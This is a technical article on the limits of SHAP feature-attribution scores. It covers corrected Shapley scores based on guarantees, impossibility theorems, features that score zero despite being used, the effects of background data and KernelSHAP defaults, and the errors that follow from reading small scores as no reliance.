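$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 + (x_1 - 1)\,s(x_1, x_2), \qquad s = \begin{cases} 1 & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \le 1, \\ 2 & x_1 > 1,\ x_2 \le 1, \\ 7x_2 - 6 & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 > 1, \\ 3 - x_2 & x_1 > 1,\ x_2 > 1. \end{cases}$$

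When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 for every $x_2$. At $(1,1)$, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by twice that increase. The four coalitions have the same values as in the tree, so $x_1$ again scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1/4. (The paper lists coalition values that would give $x_2$ a score of 1/2, but those belong to a steeper function in the same family.) The researchers say that models can behave this way however smooth they are required to be.

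### A score built on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ guarantees the output}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They call the results *corrected SHAP scores*. In the regression tree, the first feature scores 1 and the second 0. Contributions can't cancel out, because adding a feature to a coalition can create a guarantee but never destroy one. Each contribution is therefore 0 or 1, and the average is zero only if every contribution is zero. So a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant to the prediction. Political scientists use the same calculation to measure voting power, with coalitions of voters that either win or lose.

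Nobody has found a fast algorithm for the exact scores, so a program called nuSHAP estimates them from a sample of orderings. For complex models, it also checks guarantees only against a sample of inputs, so they may not hold for other inputs. For example, if the sample is the training data and an applicant's exact income occurs in no other row, income alone will appear to guarantee the output.

The corrected score detects whether a feature matters to the exact output but barely reflects how much, a drawback the tree does not show. In the credit model $3x_1 + 2x_2$, with continuous inputs and no tolerance, neither feature guarantees the output without the other, so each scores 1/2. Each would still score 1/2 if the coefficient of savings were 0.01. A tolerance would help by making features with tiny effects irrelevant, but someone has to choose its value.

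The same researchers acknowledge a version of this problem in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025). They object that the all-or-nothing value function treats all coalitions that fail to guarantee the output as equally bad, even if one rules out many more ways of changing it. They propose counting those ways. In their example, three features have the values $(2, 1, 2)$, and no single change alters the prediction. Changing the first two features together can alter it in one way, changing the first and third in four ways, and changing the last two in two ways. Fixing any two features guarantees the output, so the corrected scores are all 1/3. The finer scores divide each count equally between the two features changed, so the features' importance is in the ratio 5 : 3 : 6.

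### The comparison with SHAP

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on eleven datasets. They tested 50 randomly chosen inputs from each, except for the handwritten digits of MNIST, where they tested 20. For each input they compared the two rankings of features by *rank-biased overlap*, which with their settings is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{1}{2^k} \times (\text{share of the top } k \text{ features that both rankings include}).$$

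First place has half the weight. The table gives ranges because the researchers ranked SHAP scores both with and without their signs.

| Model | Dataset | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Iris | 0.84 |
| Decision tree | Mux6 | 0.69–0.70 |
| Logistic regression | Corral | 0.50–0.53 |
| Logistic regression | Adult | 0.31–0.37 |
| Nearest neighbors | Spambase | 0.41–0.42 |
| Nearest neighbors | Connect-4 | 0.19–0.21 |
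| Nearest neighbors | Spectf | 0.19–0.20 |
| Boosted trees | DNA | 0.17–0.43 |
| Boosted trees | Clean1 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Boosted trees | Coil2000 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Convolutional neural network | MNIST | 0.00 |

The overlaps for Iris, Mux6, Corral and Spambase are well above what two unrelated rankings would produce, so the paper's conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools fits MNIST but not the table as a whole. Two unrelated rankings of $n$ features would share $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average, which gives an expected overlap of about 0.41 for the four features of Iris, 0.30 for the six of Mux6 and Corral, and 0.03 for the 57 of Spambase. The MNIST overlap is also hard to interpret, because it compares the top five of 784 pixels, and many pixels probably have nearly equal scores.

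A low overlap means that the two definitions identify different features, but we can't tell from it which definition is wrong. It would be evidence against SHAP only if logical relevance were the right standard for importance.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, acknowledge the objection that a difference between two measures need not be a problem. They defend their standard using adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change a model's prediction. They prove that a feature is changed in some minimal adversarial example, one with no unnecessary changes, if and only if it is relevant. In the regression tree, the only minimal way to change the output at $(1,1)$ is to change $x_1$.

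The proof adds less than it seems to, because the definition of relevance in terms of changes already describes minimal adversarial examples. But it does connect relevance to something people want to know, since a rejected applicant who asks what would have to be different for the decision to change is asking about relevant features.

### What SHAP explains instead

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was meant to divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, never to find what guarantees an output. At $(1,1)$ in the tree, that difference is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if nothing else is known, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if $x_2 = 1$ is already known. These two changes average to zero. Learning $x_1 = 1$ also removes all uncertainty about the output, but a value function made of expected outputs does not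 record that.

This reply also explains the second feature's score. Knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output, because the model uses $x_2$ whenever $x_1 = 0$. The score of 1/4 is therefore correct as evidence that the model depends on $x_2$, even though $x_2$ is irrelevant to this prediction. Raskutti and colleagues take a similar position on importance measures in general, regarding different notions of relevance as answers to different scientific questions rather than competing estimates of one quantity.

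The reply is a convincing defense of the formula, but it does not justify the common reading of a small score. Someone who sees a zero next to $x_1$ and concludes that the feature had nothing to do with the prediction is wrong under either definition. Huang and Marques-Silva support their case by quoting an early account of Shapley-based explanations, which says that a feature without influence gets a contribution of 0. This is the null-player axiom, and its converse does not hold, so a feature with a contribution of 0 may still have influence.

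### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues reach a more general conclusion without using guarantees. They study what a user can infer from a feature's score about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether the output reacts to the feature at all.

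The theorems apply to every scoring method that satisfies completeness and linearity. *Completeness* is the efficiency axiom, with the average prediction taken over some baseline distribution. *Linearity* here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, but conditional SHAP lacks linearity when features are correlated.

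There are also assumptions about the data and the model:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input.
- The baseline distribution gives some probability to values of the feature outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior of interest near the input with a wide range of piecewise linear behavior farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

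Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a statistical test between two kinds of model, such as those that react to the feature and those that do not. They measure how often the test is right for each kind, taking the worst case over all models of that kind. Flipping a coin would be right half the time for each kind, so the two rates would add up to 1. Under the assumptions above, no test based on the scores can achieve a higher sum.

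A single feature is enough to see why. Its SHAP value is $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which depends on the model's output at $x$ and its average everywhere, but not on its slope at $x$. Let the feature be uniform between 0 and 2, and take the three models

$$f(x) = 5 - 10\,|x - 1|, \qquad f(x) = 10\,|x - 1| - 5, \qquad f(x) = 0.$$

All three models average zero and return 0 at $x = 0.5$. Because the output equals its average there, the feature scores zero in each model. Yet raising the feature slightly increases the first model's output at a rate of 10, decreases the second's at the same rate, and leaves the third's unchanged. The example has no interactions or correlations, so a feature can score zero where the model is steep even without them.

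Bilodeau and colleagues give a real example of the inference that the theorems rule out. In a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding rules had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival.

The theorems describe the worst case over a large class of models, so they show that no way of reading the scores works for all of those models, but not that the scores are useless for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages over randomly drawn polynomial models and run experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets, where complete and linear methods can fail as well. They find that simpler methods, such as taking the model's slope at the input, are often more reliable for questions about small changes.

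### How often exact cancellation occurs

Constructed examples prove that a relevant feature can score zero, but they do not show how common this is. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that, for any odd number $n$ of yes-or-no features from three upward, it happens in at least $2^{2^{(n-1)/2}} - 2$ classifiers. For five features, that is at least 14 classifiers out of about 4.3 billion. The bound is loose, and the paper leaves the true distribution as an open question.

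The proof uses one feature as a switch between two copies of the same rule, each applied to its own set of features. In the smallest version, the classifier returns $x_1$ if $x_3 = 0$ and $x_2$ if $x_3 = 1$. At $(1, 1, 1)$, the scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.125, 0.375 and 0. The switch, $x_3$, is relevant because $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 1$ together guarantee the output and neither does so alone. But a score of zero seems reasonable here, since both copies return 1 and flipping the switch doesn't change the output. This example is therefore much weaker evidence against SHAP than the regression tree, in which the zero-scoring feature fixes the output by itself.

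Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, checked all 65,536 possible classifiers with four yes-or-no features, treating all inputs as equally likely. In 7,800 of them, or 11.9%, a relevant feature scored exactly zero on at least one input.

Cases where flipping the zero-scoring feature would reverse the prediction are far rarer. One example is a classifier that returns $x_1$ if the other three features are all equal, and $1 - x_1$ otherwise. Flipping $x_1$ always reverses the prediction. At $(1,1,1,1)$, adding $x_1$ to a coalition of zero, one, two or three other features changes the expected output by $-1/4$, $-1/4$, $0$ and $1/2$. These changes sum to zero and each coalition size has the same total weight, so the score is zero. For a given feature and input, these changes can cancel in only one pattern. Across all choices of feature and input,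 and allowing for swapping the two classes, only 32 of the 65,536 functions contain such a case.

Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features and examined all 3,200 possible inputs. No relevant feature scored exactly zero. These datasets are artificial logic problems, so the result is weak evidence about credit or medical models. In such models, which have continuous features and outputs, an exact zero requires a numerical coincidence like $a + 3b = 4$. A score near zero requires only an approximate coincidence, as with the light reading in the office model, which scored $-0.04$.

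Raskutti and colleagues make the same distinction for causal Shapley values, which replace the usual value function with expected outputs under interventions on the features. They note that contributions can cancel, but they know of no work showing that this happens often in applications and no general condition that would rule it out.

Misleading rankings were much more common than exact zeros in the six trained trees. For three of the datasets, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at more than half of the inputs. Some of those irrelevant features may still affect the model's output at other inputs, so their scores may correctly reflect that the model depends on them. But someone who checked only the top-ranked features to find out what could change the prediction would often have checked the wrong ones.

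## What averaging over a dataset hides

Averaging SHAP scores over a dataset can hide reliance that the individual scores show. It can help when a feature scores zero on one prediction by coincidence, because a feature whose effects cancel for one applicant will usually get a nonzero score for the next. But in some models, a feature the model depends on scores zero on every row of the data, so averaging doesn't reveal it. The scores below are marginal SHAP values unless labeled otherwise.

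### Rare features and small groups

Suppose a lender's risk score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is 1 for the 1% of applicants with a past bankruptcy and 0 for everyone else. The other feature, $x_2$, is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and independent of $x_1$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is $10(x_1 - 0.01)$, which is 9.9 for applicants with a bankruptcy and $-0.1$ for the rest. Its mean absolute SHAP is therefore

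$$0.01 \times 9.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.198.$$

The bar for $x_2$ has length 0.5, two and a half times as long as the bar for bankruptcy, although a bankruptcy changes the output by 10 and flipping $x_2$ changes it by only 1. The individual scores do show the large effect of bankruptcy, which gets a score of 9.9 for a bankrupt applicant. Half the length of the bankruptcy bar comes from people who have never been bankrupt.

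If a share $p$ of applicants have a bankruptcy, the bar has length $20p(1-p)$. It is shorter than the bar for $x_2$ when $p$ is less than about 2.6%.

| Applicants with a bankruptcy | Mean absolute SHAP of $x_1$ | Root mean square SHAP of $x_1$ | Share of output variance due to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 99% |
| 10% | 1.80 | 3.00 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 29% |

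For $x_2$, mean absolute SHAP and root mean square SHAP are both 0.5, so at 1% the two measures rank the features in opposite orders. Squaring the scores before averaging gives more weight to the few large ones, but at 0.1% even root mean square SHAP ranks bankruptcy second.

A common feature can also affect the output for only a small group. Suppose the dose of a drug, $x$, matters only for the 2% of patients with a certain gene variant, so that the model's output is $f = 5gx$, where $g$ is 1 for patients with the variant and 0 for the others. If $x$ is standard normal and independent of $g$, its mean absolute SHAP value is about 2.0 among patients with the variant and 0.04 among the others. The mean over all patients is only 0.08, although one more unit of the drug changes the output by 5 for every patient with the variant.

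### The choice of background data

The bankruptcy bar is 0.198 when 1% of the background rows have a bankruptcy, as in the population. SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference value or a cluster summary for larger ones. If the reference is a typical applicant with no bankruptcy, the bar shrinks to 0.10. Everyone else without a bankruptcy then scores exactly zero for it, because replacing a 0 with a 0 changes nothing.

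When the background is a random sample, the length of the bar depends partly on which rows are drawn. An R package for computing SHAP values draws 200 random rows if the user supplies no background, according to RDocumentation. On average, two of those rows would have a bankruptcy, but 13% of such samples would have none. The bar would be 0.10 with no bankruptcies in the sample, 0.20 with two and 0.30 with four. If the rows being explained also had no bankruptcies, a sample with none would give a bar of exactly zero. The Python software sometimes uses only part of the background a user supplies. Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, it has logged a message when it does so, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026).

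The relations among features in the background matter too. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, trained small neural networks on two simulated datasets. Each had two features between $-1$ and $1$, independent in one dataset and positively correlated in the other. The rule that generated the labels was the same in both:

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi x_1^2}{180}\right) - \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x_2}{180}\right) + x_1x_2.$$

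SHAP values looked lower for the network trained on correlated data. When Barr and colleagues kept that network but used the uncorrelated data as its background, the values looked essentially the same as those of the first network. They concluded that the apparent drop came from the background, not from what the network had learned. They compared contour plots and gave no numerical measure of the difference.

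The label rule makes the result easy to understand. The angles are at most one degree, so the cosine is almost 1, the sine is almost 0, and the rule is close to $1 + x_1x_2$. For a model that returns exactly that, with both features averaging zero, the coalitions give

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \frac{x_1x_2 - c}{2},$$

where $c$ is the covariance of the two features in the background. As with the earlier model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, positive correlation raises the average prediction, and here this lowers both scores by $c/2$ at every input. With $c = 0.2$, an input with $x_1x_2 = 0.2$ gets two scores of zero. With an independent background, both would be 0.1.

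Some effects of correlation do not disappear in this way. In another experiment, Barr and colleagues added two columns that were combinations of the original features, plus two columns of noise, and trained a new network. The scores changed considerably, and adding up the parts did not recover the original scores. The new network could rely on the added columns, so the scores could have changed because the model was different.

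### A feature that scores zero on every row

Rare features have low average SHAP scores, but not zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a more serious failure, in which a feature scores exactly zero at every point in the data although the model's output clearly varies with it. Their data lie on a ring in the plane, with one feature on each axis. Marginal SHAP combines the horizontal position of one point with the vertical position of another, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. The researchers chose the model's outputs at those off-ring points so that the first feature would score zero everywhere on the ring.

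They found those outputs with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. They divided the plane into a grid and gave each cell one output. Because SHAP values are linear in the outputs, requiring every score on the ring to be zero gives a set of linear equations. The program maximizes the difference in output between two cells that differ only in the first feature, subject to those equations.

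In this example, both features take the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$, which gives a grid of nine cells that can be checked by hand. Only the four combinations in bold occur in the data, each in a quarter of the rows.

| | $x_1 = -1$ | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 1$ | 3 | **0** | $-3$ |
| $x_2 = 0$ | **$-1$** | 0 | **1** |
| $x_2 = -1$ | 3 | **0** | $-3$ |

On every row that occurs, the output equals $x_1$. At the input $(1, 0)$, the coalitions have the values

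$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(-3) + \tfrac14(-3) = -1, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1,$$

so the scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(-1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - (-1)\bigr) = 1.$$

By symmetry, the scores at $(-1, 0)$ are 0 and $-1$, and in the other two cells both scores are 0. The bar chart therefore shows 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, even though deleting $x_2$ would lose no information about the output on these data, while deleting $x_1$ would make it impossible to tell an output of 1 from an output of $-1$.

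The simpler model $f = x_1$ makes the same predictions on all four rows, but its bars are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. As *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* notes, two models that agree everywhere in the data generally get different SHAP values, because the scores also depend on what the models do elsewhere. Conditional SHAP avoids the problem here because it uses only combinations that occur. At $(1, 0)$, it gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0 for both models.

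The score is exactly zero only if the corner outputs have particular values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces them. But other values can still shrink the score. If the model returns $t$ in the two corners with $x_1 = 1$ and $-t$ in the two with $x_1 = -1$, the score of $x_1$ at $(1, 0)$ is $(3 + t)/4$. This is 1 when $t = 1$, but only 0.75 when the model returns 0 in all the corners. Training on these four combinations does not determine $t$, which depends on how the type of model extrapolates.

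### Zero scores over the extended support

In the example above, the missing scores for $x_1$ are in the corners, where they are $2$ or $-2$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, in general, a model's output can be computed without feature $i$ over the extended support, which contains every combination of individually possible values, if and only if the marginal SHAP value of feature $i$ is zero at every point in it. This requires explaining a larger set of inputs, but the background can still be ordinary data.

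With two features, the proof takes a few lines. If $\phi_1 = 0$ at an input, rearranging the Shapley formula gives

$$f(x_1, x_2) = v(\{2\}) - v(\{1\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

Here $v(\{2\})$ depends only on $x_2$, and $v(\{1\})$ only on $x_1$. If we hold $x_1$ fixed and average both sides over all values of $x_2$, the left side becomes $v(\{1\})$, by definition, and the right side becomes a constant minus $v(\{1\})$. So $v(\{1\})$ equals half of that constant whatever $x_1$ is, and the first equation then implies that $f$ does not depend on $x_1$.

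The averaging step requires the first equation to hold for every combination of the fixed $x_1$ with a possible $x_2$, so zeros on the data alone are not enough. In the nine-cell grid, the equation holds at $(1, 0)$ but fails at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$.

For more features, the researchers write the SHAP value as $\phi_i = Af - Bf$. $A$ is the weighted average of the value functions of all coalitions that include feature $i$, and $B$ is the same for coalitions without it. $Bf$ never depends on feature $i$, so if the SHAP value is zero everywhere, $Af$ does not depend on it either. The remaining step is to show that $f$ itself does not depend on feature $i$.

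$A$ turns functions that ignore feature $i$ into functions that still ignore it. If $A$ also never turns two different functions into the same one, then only a function that ignores feature $i$ can give a result that does. This step needs a finite-dimensional space of functions, and the researchers show that working in such a space is enough. The full coalition's value function is $f$ itself, with weight $1/d$ in $A$, and this term keeps different functions distinct unless the other coalitions cancel it. Ruling out cancellation is difficult because, when features are dependent, the result of averaging out one set of features and then another can depend on the order. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie algebra, the mathematics of operations whose order matters, to show that all the averaging steps can still be put in triangular form together. In that form, every diagonal entry of $A$ is at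 least $1/d$, so the other coalitions can't completely cancel the term.

The theorem shows that a main effect and an interaction can cancel at some inputs, but not at every input. So if every combination of feature values can occur in the data, and a feature's score is zero at every point, the model does not use that feature. But the theorem applies only if the scores are exactly zero at every point, and with 20 yes-or-no features there can be more than a million points to check.

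### Small scores on shuffled data

To deal with small scores, Bhattacharjee and colleagues replace the data with a version in which the features are independent. The recipe has three steps:

1. Shuffle each column of the dataset separately, so that every feature keeps its own values but loses its relation to the others.
2. Compute SHAP values for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled rows as background.
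3. Average their absolute values for each feature.

In the nine-cell grid, shuffling puts about a quarter of the rows in the corners, and the bar for $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as for $x_2$. The method needs no change to the SHAP software. The researchers recommend it as a repair for people who use SHAP to select features, not as a first choice, since better selection methods exist.

For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, suppose that the average from step 3, computed exactly, is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function $g$ of the other features satisfies

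$$\mathbb{E}^*\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2\epsilon,$$

where the star means that the average is over shuffled data. The factor $d^2$ makes this demanding. With 20 features, a guaranteed squared error under 0.01 requires $\epsilon$ below $0.01/400 = 0.000025$. A squared error of 0.01 is not especially small either, since it corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 in a predicted probability.

For many bars that look negligible, the bound gives no information. A function that always returns one half has a squared error of at most 0.25, whatever the model outputs, so a bound above 0.25 guarantees nothing new. With 20 features, $d^2\epsilon$ exceeds 0.25 when $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.000625. A bar of length 0.001 is above that threshold, though it would look empty on most charts.

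The proof contains a better bound. With independent features, recovering $f$ from $Af$ can enlarge an error by a factor of at most $d$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}^*\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2\,\mathbb{E}^*\bigl[\phi_i(X)^2\bigr].$$

To get a statement about the usual bar chart, the researchers then replace the squared score with the absolute score, which is never smaller when scores lie between $-1$ and $1$. This can make the bound much looser. If each of 20 features has a score of size 0.001, the published bound is 0.4, while the bound with squared scores is 0.0004.

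| Features | Mean absolute SHAP needed for an error under 0.01 | Root mean square SHAP needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

No factor smaller than $d^2$ works for every model. The earlier product of $d$ independent features, each $+1$ or $-1$, reaches the bound with squares. Every score has size $1/d$, so its square is $1/d^2$, while removing any one feature causes a squared error of 1.

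If no interaction in the model involves more than $k$ features, $k^2$ can replace the factor $d^2$. On shuffled data, the main effects and interactions are uncorrelated, so the error from removing a feature is the sum of the variances of every component that includes it. The mean squared score is the sum of the same variances, each divided by the square of the number of features in the component. For the log-odds of an XGBoost model with trees of depth four, the factor is 16, however many features there are. For a model without interactions, the factor is 1 and the mean squared score equals the error.

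### Why a guarantee on shuffled data may not hold on real data

All of these bounds apply to error on shuffled data. The error can be larger on the original data, because shuffling can make an important combination of values much rarer. For example, a model might return 1 if a patient has two particular symptoms and 0 otherwise. If each symptom occurs in 1% of patients, and half of the patients with one also have the other, then 0.5% of patients have both in the original data, but only 0.01% do after shuffling.

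| | Original data | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with both symptoms | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Mean absolute SHAP of the first symptom | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Smallest squared error without the first symptom | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

With two features, the published bound is $4 \times 0.0002 = 0.0008$. The error on shuffled data is well within this bound, but the error on real patients is three times as large as the bound. Shuffling also makes the bar 25 times shorter, whereas in the nine-cell grid it made the bar longer.

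Deleting several features at once can widen the gap between the error on shuffled data and the error on real data. The lender's model uses ten nearly identical bank balances, each with a weight of 0.1. On shuffled data, deleting one balance causes a squared error of 0.01, and deleting all ten causes an error of 0.1 because their effects are independent and their variances add up. On real data, the balances rise and fall together, so deleting all ten causes an error of about 1.

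A lender who wants to know how much accuracy a smaller model would lose on next month's applicants therefore needs to measure the error on real applicants.

### How KernelSHAP can set small scores to zero

The recipe computes its scores with KernelSHAP, the most popular general-purpose algorithm for estimating SHAP values. For the prediction under explanation, KernelSHAP samples coalitions, estimates their values, and fits a linear regression,

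$$v(S) \approx v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,$$

in which the coefficients must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. If the regression includes every coalition with the right weights, they are exact, as Lundberg and Lee showed. By default, the SHAP software uses $2d + 2048$ samples, which for 20 features is 2,088 out of about a million coalitions.

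Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend their bound to KernelSHAP by adding a term for sampling error:

$$d^2(\epsilon + \eta).$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest gap, over all features, between a feature's average absolute score in the sample and the value that average approaches as the sample grows. The paper cites Covert and Lee's *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) as evidence that the estimates converge quickly. But $d^2$ multiplies this error too, so with 20 features an $\eta$ of 0.0001 adds 0.04 to the bound.

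The software's default settings cause a bigger problem by limiting how many features can have a nonzero score. Before estimating the scores, KernelSHAP can run a lasso regression to select features, and any feature it leaves out gets a score of exactly zero. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) describes limiting the number of features as an option that keeps explanations easy to interpret. According to SHAP's documentation, the default for `l1_reg` has been `"num_features(10)"` since version 0.47.0, so at most ten features can have a nonzero score for any one prediction. The release notes for that version, dated March 2025, do not list the change.

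The older default selected features by a statistical criterion, but only when the sample covered less than 20% of the coalitions. With the default number of samples, this affected models with 14 or more features. The new default affects any model with more than ten. With 11 features, the software has enough samples to cover every coalition and compute exact scores, but it still sets at least one score to zero.

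Suppose a model adds up 20 independent features that are each $+1$ or $-1$, ten with a coefficient of 1 and ten with a coefficient of 0.9. The correct bars have lengths 1 and 0.9. If the selection keeps the ten stronger features for every prediction, the other ten get bars of length zero. The scores must still add up to the same total, so the remaining features receive the missing credit. When all the inputs are $+1$, the total is 19 and each of the ten scores 1.9 instead of 1. In most real models, the top ten features vary from one prediction to the next, so a feature that often just misses the selection would have a bar that is too short but not zero.

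Shuffling the columns doesn't help, because KernelSHAP selects features separately for each prediction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that their theorem applies directly to real implementations of KernelSHAP, but they define the algorithm without feature selection. Under the current default, someone who followed their procedure could get $\epsilon = 0$ for a feature that affects every prediction.

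Setting `l1_reg` to `False` turns the selection off. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation lists the same setting for its own implementation. The experiments in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) ran with the selection off because otherwise "far too many features would be filtered". Those experiments predate the default limit of ten.

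## What goes wrong when a small score is read as no reliance

*A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, a 2026 study of patients with liver abscesses, states the usual reading of SHAP scores: "a smaller SHAP value shows a lesser impact of the feature on the model". This reading can mislead people in different ways, and do different amounts of harm, depending on whether they use a SHAP chart to delete features, draw scientific conclusions, or check a model for discrimination or shortcuts.

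### Deleting features

Anyone who deletes the features with the shortest SHAP bars assumes that the model can predict about as well without them. In *REFRESH*, Sharma, Lecue and colleagues (2024) tested how well SHAP values predict the effect of a deletion. They trained XGBoost on 307,511 records from the lender Home Credit, with 466 features. To estimate how the model would perform without a feature, they subtracted that feature's SHAP value from every prediction and measured the resulting accuracy. They then removed the feature, retrained the model and compared its accuracy with the estimate.

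When Sharma and colleagues removed one feature at random from a group of correlated features, their estimate of the model's accuracy was always too pessimistic. They explain that another feature in the group can take over after retraining, and its SHAP values then rise. When they removed a whole group and subtracted the scores of all its members, the estimates came close to the actual accuracy. They grouped features using a correlation threshold of 0.7, and very low thresholds gave much larger errors.

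The experiment shows that a feature with a large score can be less necessary than it looks. The takeover also limits what we can conclude from a small score. In an example from the same paper, features $a$ and $b$ are identical and the model uses only $a$. Deleting $b$, which scores zero, doesn't change the predictions. But if we delete $a$ instead and retrain the model, it can rely entirely on $b$. A lender that deleted $b$ because of its zero score, and later lost access to $a$, would have no replacement.

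Deleting a redundant column is therefore harmless as long as its substitutes stay, but deleting every low-scoring column in a single pass can remove the substitutes too. In the lender's model with ten nearly identical bank balances, each balance scores 0.08, so a cutoff of 0.1 deletes all ten, and with them most of what the model relies on. If the analyst instead deletes one column at a time, refitting the model with ridge regression and recomputing the scores after each deletion, the remaining balances share the deleted one's weight and their scores rise. With seven balances left, each scores about 0.11 and the deletions stop, with almost no loss of accuracy.

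Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, give an example of a feature that rises in this way. They trained a boosted model on 22 features to predict which of 500 airline passengers were satisfied. Ease of online booking ranked 15th by SHAP, but fifth under a method that repeatedly removes the top feature, retrains the model and adjusts the ranking based on how the order of the remaining features changes. The dataset is small, so chance may account for some of the movement.

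Selecting features by SHAP can also work well. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained models on Lending Club loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later loans. They ranked 87 features by SHAP and found that using more than the top ten brought no substantial improvement. The ranking did not depend much on the method. The top ten features for XGBoost, ranked by SHAP, were also the top ten for an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model that mostly adds up one curve per feature and has its own importance scores. Nine of them were also in the top ten for a logistic regression, where features were ranked by their coefficients.

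They also tried to correct for correlation. Starting with the top 25 features, they removed the lower-ranked member of highly correlated pairs, unless it was in the top ten, until 20 features remained. The table compares the results by area under the ROC curve.

| Model | All 87 features | Top 20 by SHAP | 20 features after removing correlated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.6687 | 0.6641 | 0.6658 |
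| EBM | 0.6744 | 0.6720 | 0.6725 |

The correction recovered a little of the lost accuracy, presumably because the features ranked 21st to 25th added more than the redundant ones they replaced. But the gains are very small and come from a single split of the data. The procedure also addresses only redundancy among the top 25 features, which is the harmless kind. If several columns share credit and all rank below 25th, the procedure drops them all without checking their correlations.

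Encoding can create such columns. Schwartz and colleagues turned the borrower's state into a yes-or-no column for each state, and only New York's reached the top ten. The individual bars do not show how much the model relied on location as a whole. The small loss of accuracy suggests that deleting the other states did little harm, but it doesn't show that the original model ignored them, because a model can use a feature even if removing it barely reduces accuracy.

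### Drawing scientific conclusions

Researchers who use SHAP to study the world first infer something about the model from the score, then infer something about the world from the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, 91% of which used SHAP. In 42% of the papers, researchers clearly treated the explanations as findings about the data, for example by claiming to have identified what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. The wording of another 15% was ambiguous. Of the papers that clearly treated explanations this way, 76% appeared in what Ragodos and colleagues classed as top journals.

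The figure may be lower in other fields or under a narrower definition. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) covers 1,151 articles on explainable AI and science. Of these, 4.9% used explanations to propose new scientific hypotheses, and 70% of that group used SHAP. Ragodos and colleagues endorse using explanations to propose hypotheses, provided that researchers then test them by other means.

A small score can describe the model correctly and still mislead a scientist. Raskutti and colleagues describe a causal chain in which $X$ determines $M$ and $M$ determines the outcome $Y$. A model that uses only $M$ predicts $Y$ perfectly, so $X$ gets a marginal SHAP value of zero. But changing $X$ in the world would change $Y$. If $X$ were exercise, $M$ blood pressure and $Y$ heart disease, a doctor could not use the zero to decide whether patients should exercise.

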